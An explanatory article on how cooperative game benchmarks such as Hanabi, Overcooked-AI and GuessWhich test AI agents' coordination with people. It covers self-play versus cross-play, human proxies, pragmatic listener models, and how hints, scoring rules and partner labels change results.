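# How hints, scoring rules and partners shape cooperative game tests of AI with people

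## What cooperative game benchmarks measure

In a cooperative game, all the players win or lose together. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use such games as benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems, partly to test whether an AI agent can work with a person. They have used the card game Hanabi, a simplified version of the kitchen video game Overcooked, word games such as Codenames, Taboo and Decrypto, and games in which one player describes a picture that the other has to find. Alignment with a human partner here means that the person and the agent understand each other well enough to do a task together, not that the agent shares the person's values.

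In a fully cooperative game, the whole team shares a single score. Players therefore have no motive to bluff, and a team that fails has usually lacked skill, luck or understanding. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which each player also sees only part of the situation, which gives the players something to communicate. Overcooked is a partial exception, since both cooks see the whole kitchen but neither knows what the other is about to do.

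Success at chess or Go is poor evidence that an agent can cooperate. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate why with a small example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In a competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 that requires a matching move from its partner, but the partner makes a different move and both get 1. An agent that assumes everyone else plays perfectly therefore loses nothing against a weak opponent but may score much lower with a weak partner. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) add in *The Hanabi Challenge* that the optimal strategies of a two-player competitive game are interchangeable, whereas the value of a strategy in Hanabi depends on what strategies its teammates use.

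### Four meanings of alignment with a partner

The most common measure is the joint score. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, award a pair 20 points for each soup it delivers and use the total as a proxy for how well the two coordinate. But a strong player can raise a team's score without coordinating with anyone. Mixed teams of people and AI agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage may have come from the agents' individual ability.

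Understanding what another player meant by a message is a separate skill. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints (messages sent within the game). A person who hints "this card is red" may mean "play it", and a partner who learns only the colour has missed that meaning. People can misread AI agents too. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, a code that a human newcomer would not guess. To test understanding directly, a researcher needs to know what the sender meant, or at least how much the words alone conveyed. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates the latter for Hanabi.

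Some benchmarks also measure whether partners come to use the same words. People who must refer repeatedly to an object that is hard to describe settle on a name for it, often one that only they use. Psycholinguists call this lexical entrainment, and *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes the result as a temporary "conceptual pact" about how to refer to the object. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, measure it with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two descriptions share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. "Ice skater" followed by "the skater" scores 1/3. Two players can both say "the dancer" and have different figures in mind, so high overlap is at most a sign of common ground, which Poelitz, Doshi-Velez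 and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, define far more broadly as shared beliefs, assumptions, goals and awareness of the situation.

Finally, benchmarks can measure whether people like an agent or prefer it to another. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded participants' opinions separately from game reward. Participants rated each of three AI partners after a game on qualities such as predictability and adaptability, then ranked all three at the end. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaire scales for the same purpose. These methods record people's impressions, and a person can think well of an obliging partner that lowers the team's score.

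A test of one of these does not measure the others. Two cautious players may understand every hint and still run out of cards with a low score, while another pair may do well with long descriptions and never settle on shared names. Jones and colleagues therefore record accuracy alongside message length, word overlap and partner ratings. When a paper's abstract uses the word "aligned", it helps to check which of these the experiment recorded.

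### Codes, copies and strangers

Suppose a sender sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and can only switch a lamp on or off. A receiver sees the lamp and names the side. Team A agrees that "on" means heads, and Team B agrees that it means tails. Both codes work perfectly within their own teams, but if the teams swapped receivers, every guess would be wrong.

| | Receiver from Team A | Receiver from Team B |
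|---|---|---|
| Sender from Team A | 100% | 0% |
| Sender from Team B | 0% | 100% |

The mixed teams' scores of zero are worse than guessing, which would give 50%. The players are as able and consistent as before, but the receiver misreads the lamp every time.

Self-play means testing an agent with a copy of itself, as in the cells marked 100%. It is also a way of training in which one program controls all the players and improves their strategies together. Cross-play means testing an agent with a partner that was trained or built separately. For agents that learn a game by practice, that partner is often just another run of the same training program from a different random start. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that learn in self-play to avoid collisions by swerving. Some runs learn to swerve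 left and others right, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Large language models, which generate text, usually play from a written description of the game. For these models, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, treat two instances of one model with the same prompt as self-play and two different models as cross-play. They warn that even two instances of one model may not follow compatible strategies.

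The lamp codes are conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), the philosopher David Lewis described a convention in 1969 as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is an example, because driving on the left would work as well but nobody gains by switching alone. Researchers on cooperative games use the word more loosely, for any shared way of choosing or interpreting messages or actions that the rules do not fix. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of the convention, knows that the others know, and so on. A trained agent may lack this knowledge, and Bard and colleagues call talk of a learned strategy's "conventions" a convenient abstraction. Conventions also vary in how widely they are shared. *From partners to populations* (2021) models people as learning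 how each partner uses words while carrying part of what they learn over to new partners. So a person brings habits from a whole community to the first round and builds others with this partner as they play.

Zero-shot coordination is working with a new partner without prior agreement, shared training or practice together. Hu and colleagues defined the term more narrowly in 2020. Under their definition, independent designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on the resulting strategies or on names for the moves. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, so two trained separately match one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the better choice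 with a new partner because it is the only one that stands out.

Treutlein and colleagues explain that separate training in this setting stands in for the separate reasoning that people do when they face a coordination problem. The setting still differs from meeting a person in two ways. First, people rely on the labels that it removes. Faced with real levers, two strangers might both pull the first one, or the red one. Language models get such labels back because they read a description in words, as Hayler and colleagues point out. Second, the setting assumes that the partner has also prepared for strangers by the same method, which a person has not. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore use the term "ad hoc teamplay" for work with unfamiliar teammates of any origin. Good cross-play among agents trained by one method is evidence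 about that method, but only indirect evidence about how those agents would play with people.

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) built a game in which a player can rely on a code that the partner may not share, or give up points for a safer option. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch a lamp on or leave it off for free, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too, or quit for 1 point. Bob then either names the animal, for 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong, or quits for half a point. A pair with a shared code earns 10 by using the lamp. Removing the barrier earns 5 with any competent Bob. If *p* is the chance that Bob shares Alice's code and he always guesses, using the lamp earns 20*p* − 10 on average, which exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, Alice should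 remove the barrier. Players can easily overestimate *p*. In one exchange that Hayler and colleagues reproduce, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" would usually stand for the cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention.

Because people are costly to recruit and experiments with them are hard to repeat exactly, researchers often test agents with a human proxy, a program trained on records of human play. The usual first step is behaviour cloning, in which the program learns to predict the move a person made in a given game state. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings of human pairs in two and trained a model on each part. They trained some of their agents with one model and used the other as the test partner. Clones play badly in positions missing from the recordings, so Dizdarević and colleagues improve theirs through self-play, with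 a penalty for straying from the cloned behaviour. Every laboratory can then test its agents with the same inexpensive partner under the same conditions. But a proxy represents the people in its recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues used games from one website whose community follows a written set of Hanabi conventions, so their proxies may play rather differently from a casual player.

### Literal and pragmatic listeners

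The literal content of a hint is what its words and the game's rules alone rule in or out. A listener can infer more than this, without any earlier agreement with the speaker, by asking why the speaker chose that hint. The standard mathematical account of this inference is the Rational Speech Acts model, which Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*.

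Three objects lie on a table: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say one word out of "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". The speaker says "blue". Write |*w*| for the number of objects that a word *w* fits. A literal listener divides belief equally among them:

$$L_0(o \mid w) = \frac{1}{|w|} \text{ if } w \text{ fits } o, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

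"Blue" fits two objects, so each blue object gets 1/2. The model then supposes a speaker who favours words that would narrow things down for a literal listener, choosing among the words that fit the intended object in proportion to how specific they are:

$$S(w \mid o) = \frac{1/|w|}{\sum_{w' \text{ fits } o} 1/|w'|}$$

A speaker who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square". Each word fits two objects, so the chance of "blue" is 1/2. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue", with weight 1/2, or "circle", with weight 1 because it fits only one object. The chance of "blue" is then (1/2) / (1/2 + 1), or 1/3. The pragmatic listener works backwards from this speaker by Bayes' rule, where *P*(*o*) is the chance, before anyone speaks, that *o* is the object in question:

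$$L_1(o \mid w) = \frac{S(w \mid o)\,P(o)}{\sum_{o'} S(w \mid o')\,P(o')}$$

If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, the blue square gets (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), which is 3/5.

| Object | Literal listener hears "blue" | Chance that a speaker who means it says "blue" | Pragmatic listener hears "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Blue circle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

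People reason this way in ordinary talk. If the speaker had meant the circle, "circle" would have been the better word. The shift is modest because this speaker favours the better word but doesn't always choose it. Frank and Goodman's full derivation includes a parameter, α, for how strictly the speaker picks the most useful word, and they set it to 1. At α = 4, the blue square's probability would be 17/19.

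Frank and Goodman tested the model on several hundred people online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use, and another bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. A third group knew only that the speaker had used a word unfamiliar to the group, and Frank and Goodman used their bets to measure *P*(*o*), the prominence of each object before any message. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the listeners' average bets, and at 0.87 excluding the easy cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. These results strongly support the model as a description of groups in one-word games, but they don't show how any one person reasons or how a pair behaves over a long game.

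The measured *P*(*o*) can differ between partners. If a listener finds the circle twice as eye-catching as either square, the same formula gives the blue circle 4/7 and the blue square 3/7, so the best guess becomes the blue circle. Two players can therefore reason correctly about each other's intentions and still fail if different things strike them as obvious.

### The choices behind a test

An experimenter has to decide which hints players may give and what they give up for each one, how to score the game, who the partner will be, and what to tell each player. Each decision can change the result even if the agent stays the same.

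Rules that restrict some hints also affect what the remaining hints mean. If the rules ban the word "circle" in the game with three objects, a speaker who means the blue circle can only say "blue". A pragmatic listener who knows of the ban then gives the circle a probability of 2/3 and the square 1/3, whereas without the ban the square is more likely. Word costs also change what "blue" means. Frank and Goodman's speaker subtracts a word's cost from its usefulness, and if "circle" costs about 0.7 units more than the other words (the natural logarithm of 2), the pragmatic listener gives each blue object 1/2. In Hanabi, a hint names one colour or one rank and uses up a token from a small shared supply. In the picture games, the director, who describes the target, can usually write at any length to the matcher, who must find it. Longer descriptions take people more effort, which encourages them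 to be brief, but Jones and colleagues observe that a language model has no natural counterpart to this effort.

Scoring rules determine how much risk is sensible. If a wrong guess in the cat-and-dog game lost no points, the lamp would be worth 10*p. With a stranger who guesses right half the time, it would be as good as the barrier, and insisting on the barrier would no longer look wise. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) describes a picture game that gives 1 point for a right choice and takes away 2 for a wrong one. The round continues after a wrong choice, so a pair that errs once and then succeeds ends the round a point down. In Hanabi, the third mistake ends the game. A team that has 20 points at that moment scores 0 under strict scoring and keeps all 20 under partial scoring. Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research used partial scoring, although the game's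 published rules use strict scoring.

An agent can be tested with a copy of itself, a separately built agent, a human proxy or a person. Low scores in human-AI pairs could mean that the agent plays badly, that the people do, or that they do not work well together. Comparing these pairs with human-human and AI-AI pairs on the same task helps separate the explanations. If human-human and AI-AI pairs both do well, the most likely explanation is that the people and the agent do not work well together.

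What players are told about each other is the easiest of these choices to overlook. A partner label is whatever a player is told about who the partner is, true or false. Jones and colleagues gave their participants no label. The instructions said only "partner", and the model received the same instructions with some additions about the format of its answers. Hayler and colleagues told their models that the score would depend on play with independently built partners, and in one variant told them that the other player was an identical instance of the same model. Such additions to a model's prompt are help from the experimenter, whereas hints pass between players. This help can change which move is right. If Alice has good reason to think that Bob is her copy, and that her copies all use one code, she should switch on the lamp and save the 5 points.

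## GuessWhich and Overcooked: gains with AI partners, tested on people

An agent that practises with an AI partner can raise the pair's score without becoming a better partner for a person. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, tested for this with GuessWhich, a picture-guessing game. The AI player, ALICE, sees a secret photograph, and the person sees a pool of similar ones. Both get a one-sentence caption of the secret photograph, written by another program and sometimes wrong. The person makes a first guess from the caption, then asks nine questions, choosing the most likely picture after each answer. After the ninth answer, the person clicks on pictures until they find the secret one. The score is the average number of guesses this takes, so lower is better.

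Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared two versions of ALICE. The first had learned to imitate people's answers from records of conversations about pictures. The second had the same training and then practised answering questions from another program, QBOT. This practice used reinforcement learning, in which programs adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. Earlier research had found that the practice greatly helped the AI-AI pair, moving the right picture from about 1,000th place to about 500th, on average, in QBOT's ranking of about 10,000 pictures.

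The human players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each played ten games with one version of ALICE and could not take part again. Chattopadhyay and colleagues collected 28 full sets of games for each of the two versions, or 560 games in total, which implies 56 people. Players earned $5, plus a bonus of up to $3 for good guesses.

People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the first version and 7.19 with the version that had practised. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large). Players also rated the two versions about equally on six qualities, including accuracy and how well ALICE seemed to understand their questions.

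| Who asks the questions | Guesses with imitation-only ALICE | Guesses with practised ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| QBOT before practice | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| QBOT after practice | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress in AI-AI pairs does not seem to predict progress in human-AI pairs. Their table suggests that this is because the human test replaced QBOT, the questioner, with a person. QBOT accounted for nearly all of the AI-AI pair's improvement from 5.6 guesses to 4.7, and with the same QBOT, switching ALICEs saved at most 0.3 guesses. The human test also could not detect a benefit that small, since each human average has a margin of error of more than half a guess. GuessWhich is therefore good evidence that a pair's score is a poor measure of either member alone, but weaker evidence that an AI's practice with another AI fails to help its human partners.

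### The Overcooked kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built the Overcooked-AI benchmark two years later. Two cooks move around a small kitchen on a grid. At each time step both act at once, and each can move in one of four directions, stay put, or use whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 steps. The cooks cannot send messages, so each has to work out the other's plans from their movements.

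The five original layouts make different demands:

| Layout | What the cooks have to manage |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a very small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each cook does the jobs closest to hand |
| Coordination Ring | Moving around a narrow loop without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Passing onions and dishes across a counter, because neither cook can reach everything |
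| Counter Circuit | Discovering that handing onions over the central counter is faster than carrying them round |

Carroll and colleagues trained three kinds of agents. The first kind trained in self-play. The second trained in a population of three, where the agents practised with one another and altered copies of the best replaced the worst. The third practised with the first of the two behaviour clones made from recordings of human pairs, and the second clone served as the human proxy in the tests. They dropped recorded games that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 pairs per layout.

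With this proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents scored far lower than they did with agents of their own type. They struggled to match even the first clone, which only imitated people. Agents trained with the first clone did much better, though not as well as those trained with the test proxy itself.

Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The clone-trained agents outscored both other types in three layouts and roughly matched the better of the two in the others. Over all layouts, their lead was significant against the self-play agents (*p* = .01) and the population-trained agents (*p* < .01). These figures exclude 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, and in many others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Participants knew that they were playing with an AI, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that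 some were trying to find out what would break it. With the 41 games included, the lead over the population-trained agents remained significant, but the lead over the self-play agents fell just short of significance (*p* = .06). The results with people thus agree with those from the proxy but are less decisive.

People probably narrowed the gap by adapting, which a clone cannot do. In Cramped Room, self-play agents carried finished soups along one fixed route even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to step aside. In Coordination Ring, these agents usually went only clockwise or only anticlockwise for a given job, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The clone-trained agents more often went the way the person chose when carrying onions.

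Carroll and colleagues also considered whether their result came from the variety of situations in training rather than the clone's resemblance to a person. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so practising with one takes an agent into more kinds of situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population training should also have provided variety and had not solved the problem. But they allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost points, and proposed training a single agent on many different kitchens to test this.

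### A proxy that mostly stands still

Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) report in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* that 58% of the actions in the recordings of human play are "do nothing". They suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react at every step. A program that learns to predict these actions will stand still most of the time. In every layout except Forced Coordination, an agent paired with such a partner can score well by doing all the cooking itself, which is useful but requires little coordination.

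Researchers have patched the proxy in different ways. Carroll and colleagues made it take a random action after three steps in the same position. The developers of PECAN, a later method, kept that rule and also removed "do nothing" from the proxy's options, as did Mahlau and colleagues. Their proxy therefore never chooses to stand still, although the people it imitates did so more than half the time. The game also varies. In some versions a cook can start the pot before all three onions are in, which produces a worthless soup and makes the game considerably harder to learn. Mahlau and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell which version a paper used. Two papers that report "reward with the human proxy in Cramped Room" can therefore have used different partners and different versions of the game.

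A proxy with unrealistic habits might still put training methods in the right order. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked this by ranking five methods in two layouts, both by their scores with people and by their scores with various proxies. They measured agreement between the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

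| Test partner | Agreement with people, Coordination Ring | Agreement with people, Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the order lowers the figure from 1 to 0.90, so the small differences mean little. The proxy's 0.60 in Counter Circuit matters more, because the method that did best with people came third with the proxy. Plain self-play came last with people and with every test partner. The test partners are evidently more useful for spotting a bad method than for choosing among good ones.

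The proxy undervalued hidden-utility self-play, a method from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023). In the paper's opening example, a kitchen has both onions and tomatoes, and a person wants to cook only tomato soup. The AI partner had trained by fictitious co-play, practising with a collection of self-play agents and earlier versions of them. It ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions, and the mixed soups were worth nothing. Its practice partners had all tried to score as efficiently as possible, so it had never trained with a cook who had a preference. Hidden-utility self-play adds partners with such preferences to the training.

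Wang and colleagues built their own test partners on a similar principle. They gave each one extra reward for particular events in the game, then selected a set of partners that called for different responses. They scored an agent by dividing its points with each partner by the points of an agent trained specially for that partner, rather than by averaging points. This way, an agent isn't penalized when its partner is one no agent could do well with. Building partners this way requires no human recordings, but someone has to decide in advance which events a person might care about.

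### Why agents fail with strangers in the old layouts

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, returned to the possibility that Carroll and colleagues had set aside. They argue that agents can do worse in cross-play than in self-play for three reasons. One of the agents may have learned badly. The agents may follow conflicting conventions, as when one takes a lit lamp to mean "cat" and the other "dog". Or their strategies may be compatible but brittle, so that an agent stops functioning when a small difference in timing or position puts it in a situation that never came up in training. They consider only the conflict of conventions a true coordination problem.

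They show the difference with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice sees the animal and presses any one of several buttons. Each button is wired to two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which of the two lights up. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell the animal from whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even, so they need no prior agreement. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play and then exchanged partners, the new pairs failed, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob that had practised with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

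The agents in the public demonstration of Overcooked-AI were similarly brittle. When Gessler and colleagues played with them, leaving plates on several counters was enough to stop the agents from cooking. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down, although they could still have made soup.

To find out how much of the cross-play gap had this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with one change, which they call state augmentation. They had these second ten play with one another, saved every tenth situation, and started each agent's practice games from situations drawn at random from those saved. They refreshed the collection ten times during training. Each agent still practised only with itself, so no two agents could settle on a shared convention, but they did practise getting out of the kinds of situations that unfamiliar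 partners create.

| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Gap | State augmentation: self-play / cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

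Two of the layouts had no gap. In the other three, cross-play scores rose sharply, and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues also argue that because both cooks see the entire kitchen, neither has information the other needs. Each can work out a good joint plan from the current situation and carry out its own half, and they fail only if the two plans clash immediately. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the old layouts mainly test whether an agent can handle unfamiliar situations, and are unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

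That verdict fits four of the layouts better than the fifth. State augmentation removed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination and 58% in Counter Circuit, but only 40% in Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remains. Some of that gap may come from situations that the training still missed. But two cooks in Coordination Ring can also prefer opposite directions round the loop, which is a small conflict of conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) offers some evidence from 25 people who played the same layout with four agents, one of them trained by CoMeDi, a method that builds a varied set of practice partners. Of 5,000 situations that the CoMeDi agent met in games with people, 2,349 fitted one particular convention with a probability above 50%. Conventions seem to have contributed to the failures in Coordination Ring, even if unfamiliar situations caused more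 of them.

Gessler and colleagues also tested agents paired with other agents. Their experiment shows why separately trained agents fail when paired, and their trial with the demonstration suggests that people can trigger the same breakdowns. The trial does not cover the case of a person who wants tomato soup.

### Hidden recipes and costly buttons

For the new benchmark, Gessler and colleagues limited each cook's view to a set distance. They added more ingredients and a randomly chosen recipe, shown on an indicator that only nearby cooks can read. In the new coordination layouts, one cook knows the recipe and the other must find it out. Cooks still cannot talk, but they can place an item on a counter as a signal or let the other cook watch them. The layouts come in three families, each with a simple and a harder version, and differ in what else can convey the recipe.

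| Simple version of the layout | How the other cook can learn the recipe | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | State augmentation: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | A button displays it, at a cost in points | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | A signal confirms each correct delivery, so the pair can try out a code and keep what works | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 |
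| Demo Cook | The informed cook puts the right ingredient in the pot where the other can see it | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 |

Grounded Coordination turns the original cat-and-dog choice into a kitchen task. The button corresponds to the barrier that Alice could remove for a penalty, and an onion on the middle counter corresponds to the lamp. Self-play agents learned to avoid the button's penalty by using private signals like the onion. These signals meant nothing with unfamiliar partners, and the agents froze or repeatedly delivered the wrong soups, which pushed scores below zero.

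State augmentation helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook layout, where the message is an action that makes sense to anyone. In the other two, cross-play scores stayed negative, so familiarity with more situations was not enough. Training methods designed for unfamiliar partners didn't solve the problem either. The best cross-play score in simple Grounded Coordination was 46, from fictitious co-play, while self-play agents scored 154 with themselves. The Test-Time layouts are even harder for these methods because no fixed strategy works, and the pair has to invent a code during the game and revise it when a delivery fails.

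### The original layouts in 2026

Researchers still use the old layouts. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report results for the five original layouts, with human proxies made from the 2019 recordings, and mention OvercookedV2 as a possible further test. They put the number of papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked at more than 700.

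Their experiment does, however, go further than the usual one. They trained agents on many computer-generated kitchens and kept the five original kitchens out of training, much as Carroll and colleagues had proposed in 2019. They first produced a set of self-play agents that could cook in many kitchens, then trained a final agent to work with all of them. In a test with 73 people, each person played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, even though four of those had trained on the layout being tested. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The four agents trained on a single layout failed in 100 other generated kitchens, which suggests that much of the earlier progress in Overcooked consisted of learning particular layouts.

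A proxy score without such a test is harder to interpret. It is evidence about how an agent copes with an uneven partner that it did not train with. It cannot show whether the agent would pass on information or understand a signal, since the old layouts hide nothing. It also does not reliably estimate how many points the agent would earn with a person. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) gives figures for comparing proxy and human scores directly. It tests an older agent, HiPT, and a new one, IAD. Both first choose a general pattern of behaviour and then individual moves, but IAD gets extra reward in training for making its patterns distinct. Both played all five layouts with a proxy and with 24 people.

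| Layout | With the proxy: HiPT / IAD | With people: HiPT / IAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 / 149 | 80 / 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 / 124 | 136 / 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 / 97 | 46 / 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 / 44 | 40 / 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 / 35 | 20 / 35 |

The method that scored best with the proxy also scored best with people every time. The proxy's scores were much less accurate, too low by more than a third in Asymmetric Advantages and too high by more than half in Coordination Ring. The proxy also underestimated the new method's gain in Counter Circuit, where IAD led HiPT by 25% with the proxy and 58% with people, and overestimated it in Asymmetric Advantages, where the lead was 88% with the proxy and 46% with people.

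Ahmad and colleagues tested only two agents with people, IAD and HiPT, to keep the sessions short. They left out fictitious co-play, which had outscored HiPT in all five layouts when paired with the proxy. The human results therefore compare IAD only with the weaker of its two main rivals, as judged by scores with the proxy.

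## Hanabi: the same agents with copies, strangers and people

In Hanabi, unlike the original Overcooked kitchens, each player needs information that only the others have, because players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck contains 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold five cards each in a game for two or three players, and four each in a game for four or five. The team tries to build a pile in each colour, from the 1 up to the 5.

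On each turn, a player chooses one of these actions:

- Giving a hint. The player picks one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in another player's hand, which must contain at least one. Each hint uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discarding a card, which recovers a token. Players cannot discard while the team has all eight.
- Playing a card. If it is the next card that its pile needs, it goes on the pile. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

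After discarding or playing a card, the player draws a new one. Completing a pile also recovers a token. The game ends when all five piles are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out. Each card on a pile is worth a point, for a maximum of 25, and under strict scoring a team that loses its third life scores zero.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team starts with eight hint tokens. Of the 25 cards it does not need, at least eight are still in the players' hands when the deck runs out, so it can discard no more than 17 for tokens. The first four completed piles return one token each, and the fifth is completed too late for its token to be used. Fully identifying a card takes both its colour and its rank, so even though one hint can cover several cards, 29 hints are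 too few to identify all 25 cards the team wants to play.

A good team therefore gets more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla take turns in that order, and that the only card on the table is a white 1. Anna tells Carla that one of her cards is a 2. Carla will assume that it is the white 2, the only 2 that can be played, and that she should play it. But Ben can see that it is the red 2, and that playing it now would lose the team a life. The best explanation for Anna's hint is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and that Anna expects him to play it before Carla's turn. He plays it, and Carla's red 2 becomes playable. Experienced players call this move a finesse. It uses one token to get two cards played, but if Ben doesn't work this out, the team loses a life and a useful card.

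Programs can put far more into a hint. HatBot, written for five players, uses a single hint to give each of the other four a recommendation, with a trick from puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat. Each recommendation is to play or discard one of four cards, which makes eight options, numbered from 0 to 7. HatBot adds up the four recommendations and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. It can hint a colour or a rank to any of the four players, so it has eight kinds of hint, one for each remainder. If the recommendations are 3, 6, 1 and 5, they add up to 15, and the remainder is 7. The third player can see the other hands and works out the 3, the 6 and the 5, which add up to 14 and leave a remainder of 6. The third player's own number must therefore be 1, which brings the remainder to 7.

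WTFWThat, a program that uses a related code, averages 24.89 points with five players, while SmartBot, whose rules follow common human conventions, averages 20.25. But a newcomer who takes one of WTFWThat's hints literally will miss nearly everything it conveys.

### The two challenges of 2019

Bard and colleagues proposed two tests. In one, the self-play challenge, agents train together to reach the highest average score they can as a team. Researchers may train the agents for up to 100 million turns, which favours methods that learn quickly, or for as long as they like.

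The ad hoc challenge pairs the tested agent with partners it has never met, drawn from a held-out pool. Before each trial, the agent receives ten sample games that the partner played with copies of itself. It then plays one game with that partner, and the experimenter wipes the agent's memory afterwards. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per partner, with at least 100 different sets of sample games. In games for three or more, copies of one partner fill all the remaining seats, since two different partners might misunderstand each other and lower the score through no fault of the tested agent. The sample games make this task easier in one respect than zero-shot coordination, where players have no record of each other's play, because an agent can succeed by recognising the partner's conventions and adopting them.

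The first results in two-player self-play were good. The best learning agent, BAD, averaged 23.92. Another, ACHA, trained for 20 billion turns and reached 22.73, close to SmartBot's 22.99. With five players, ACHA scored only 16.80.

In an initial test of ad hoc play, Bard and colleagues paired ten separately trained ACHA agents with one another and with a Rainbow agent. Every agent averaged 20 points or more with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner except a copy of themselves. None of the agents could use sample games, so the experiment measured only whether their conventions happened to match.

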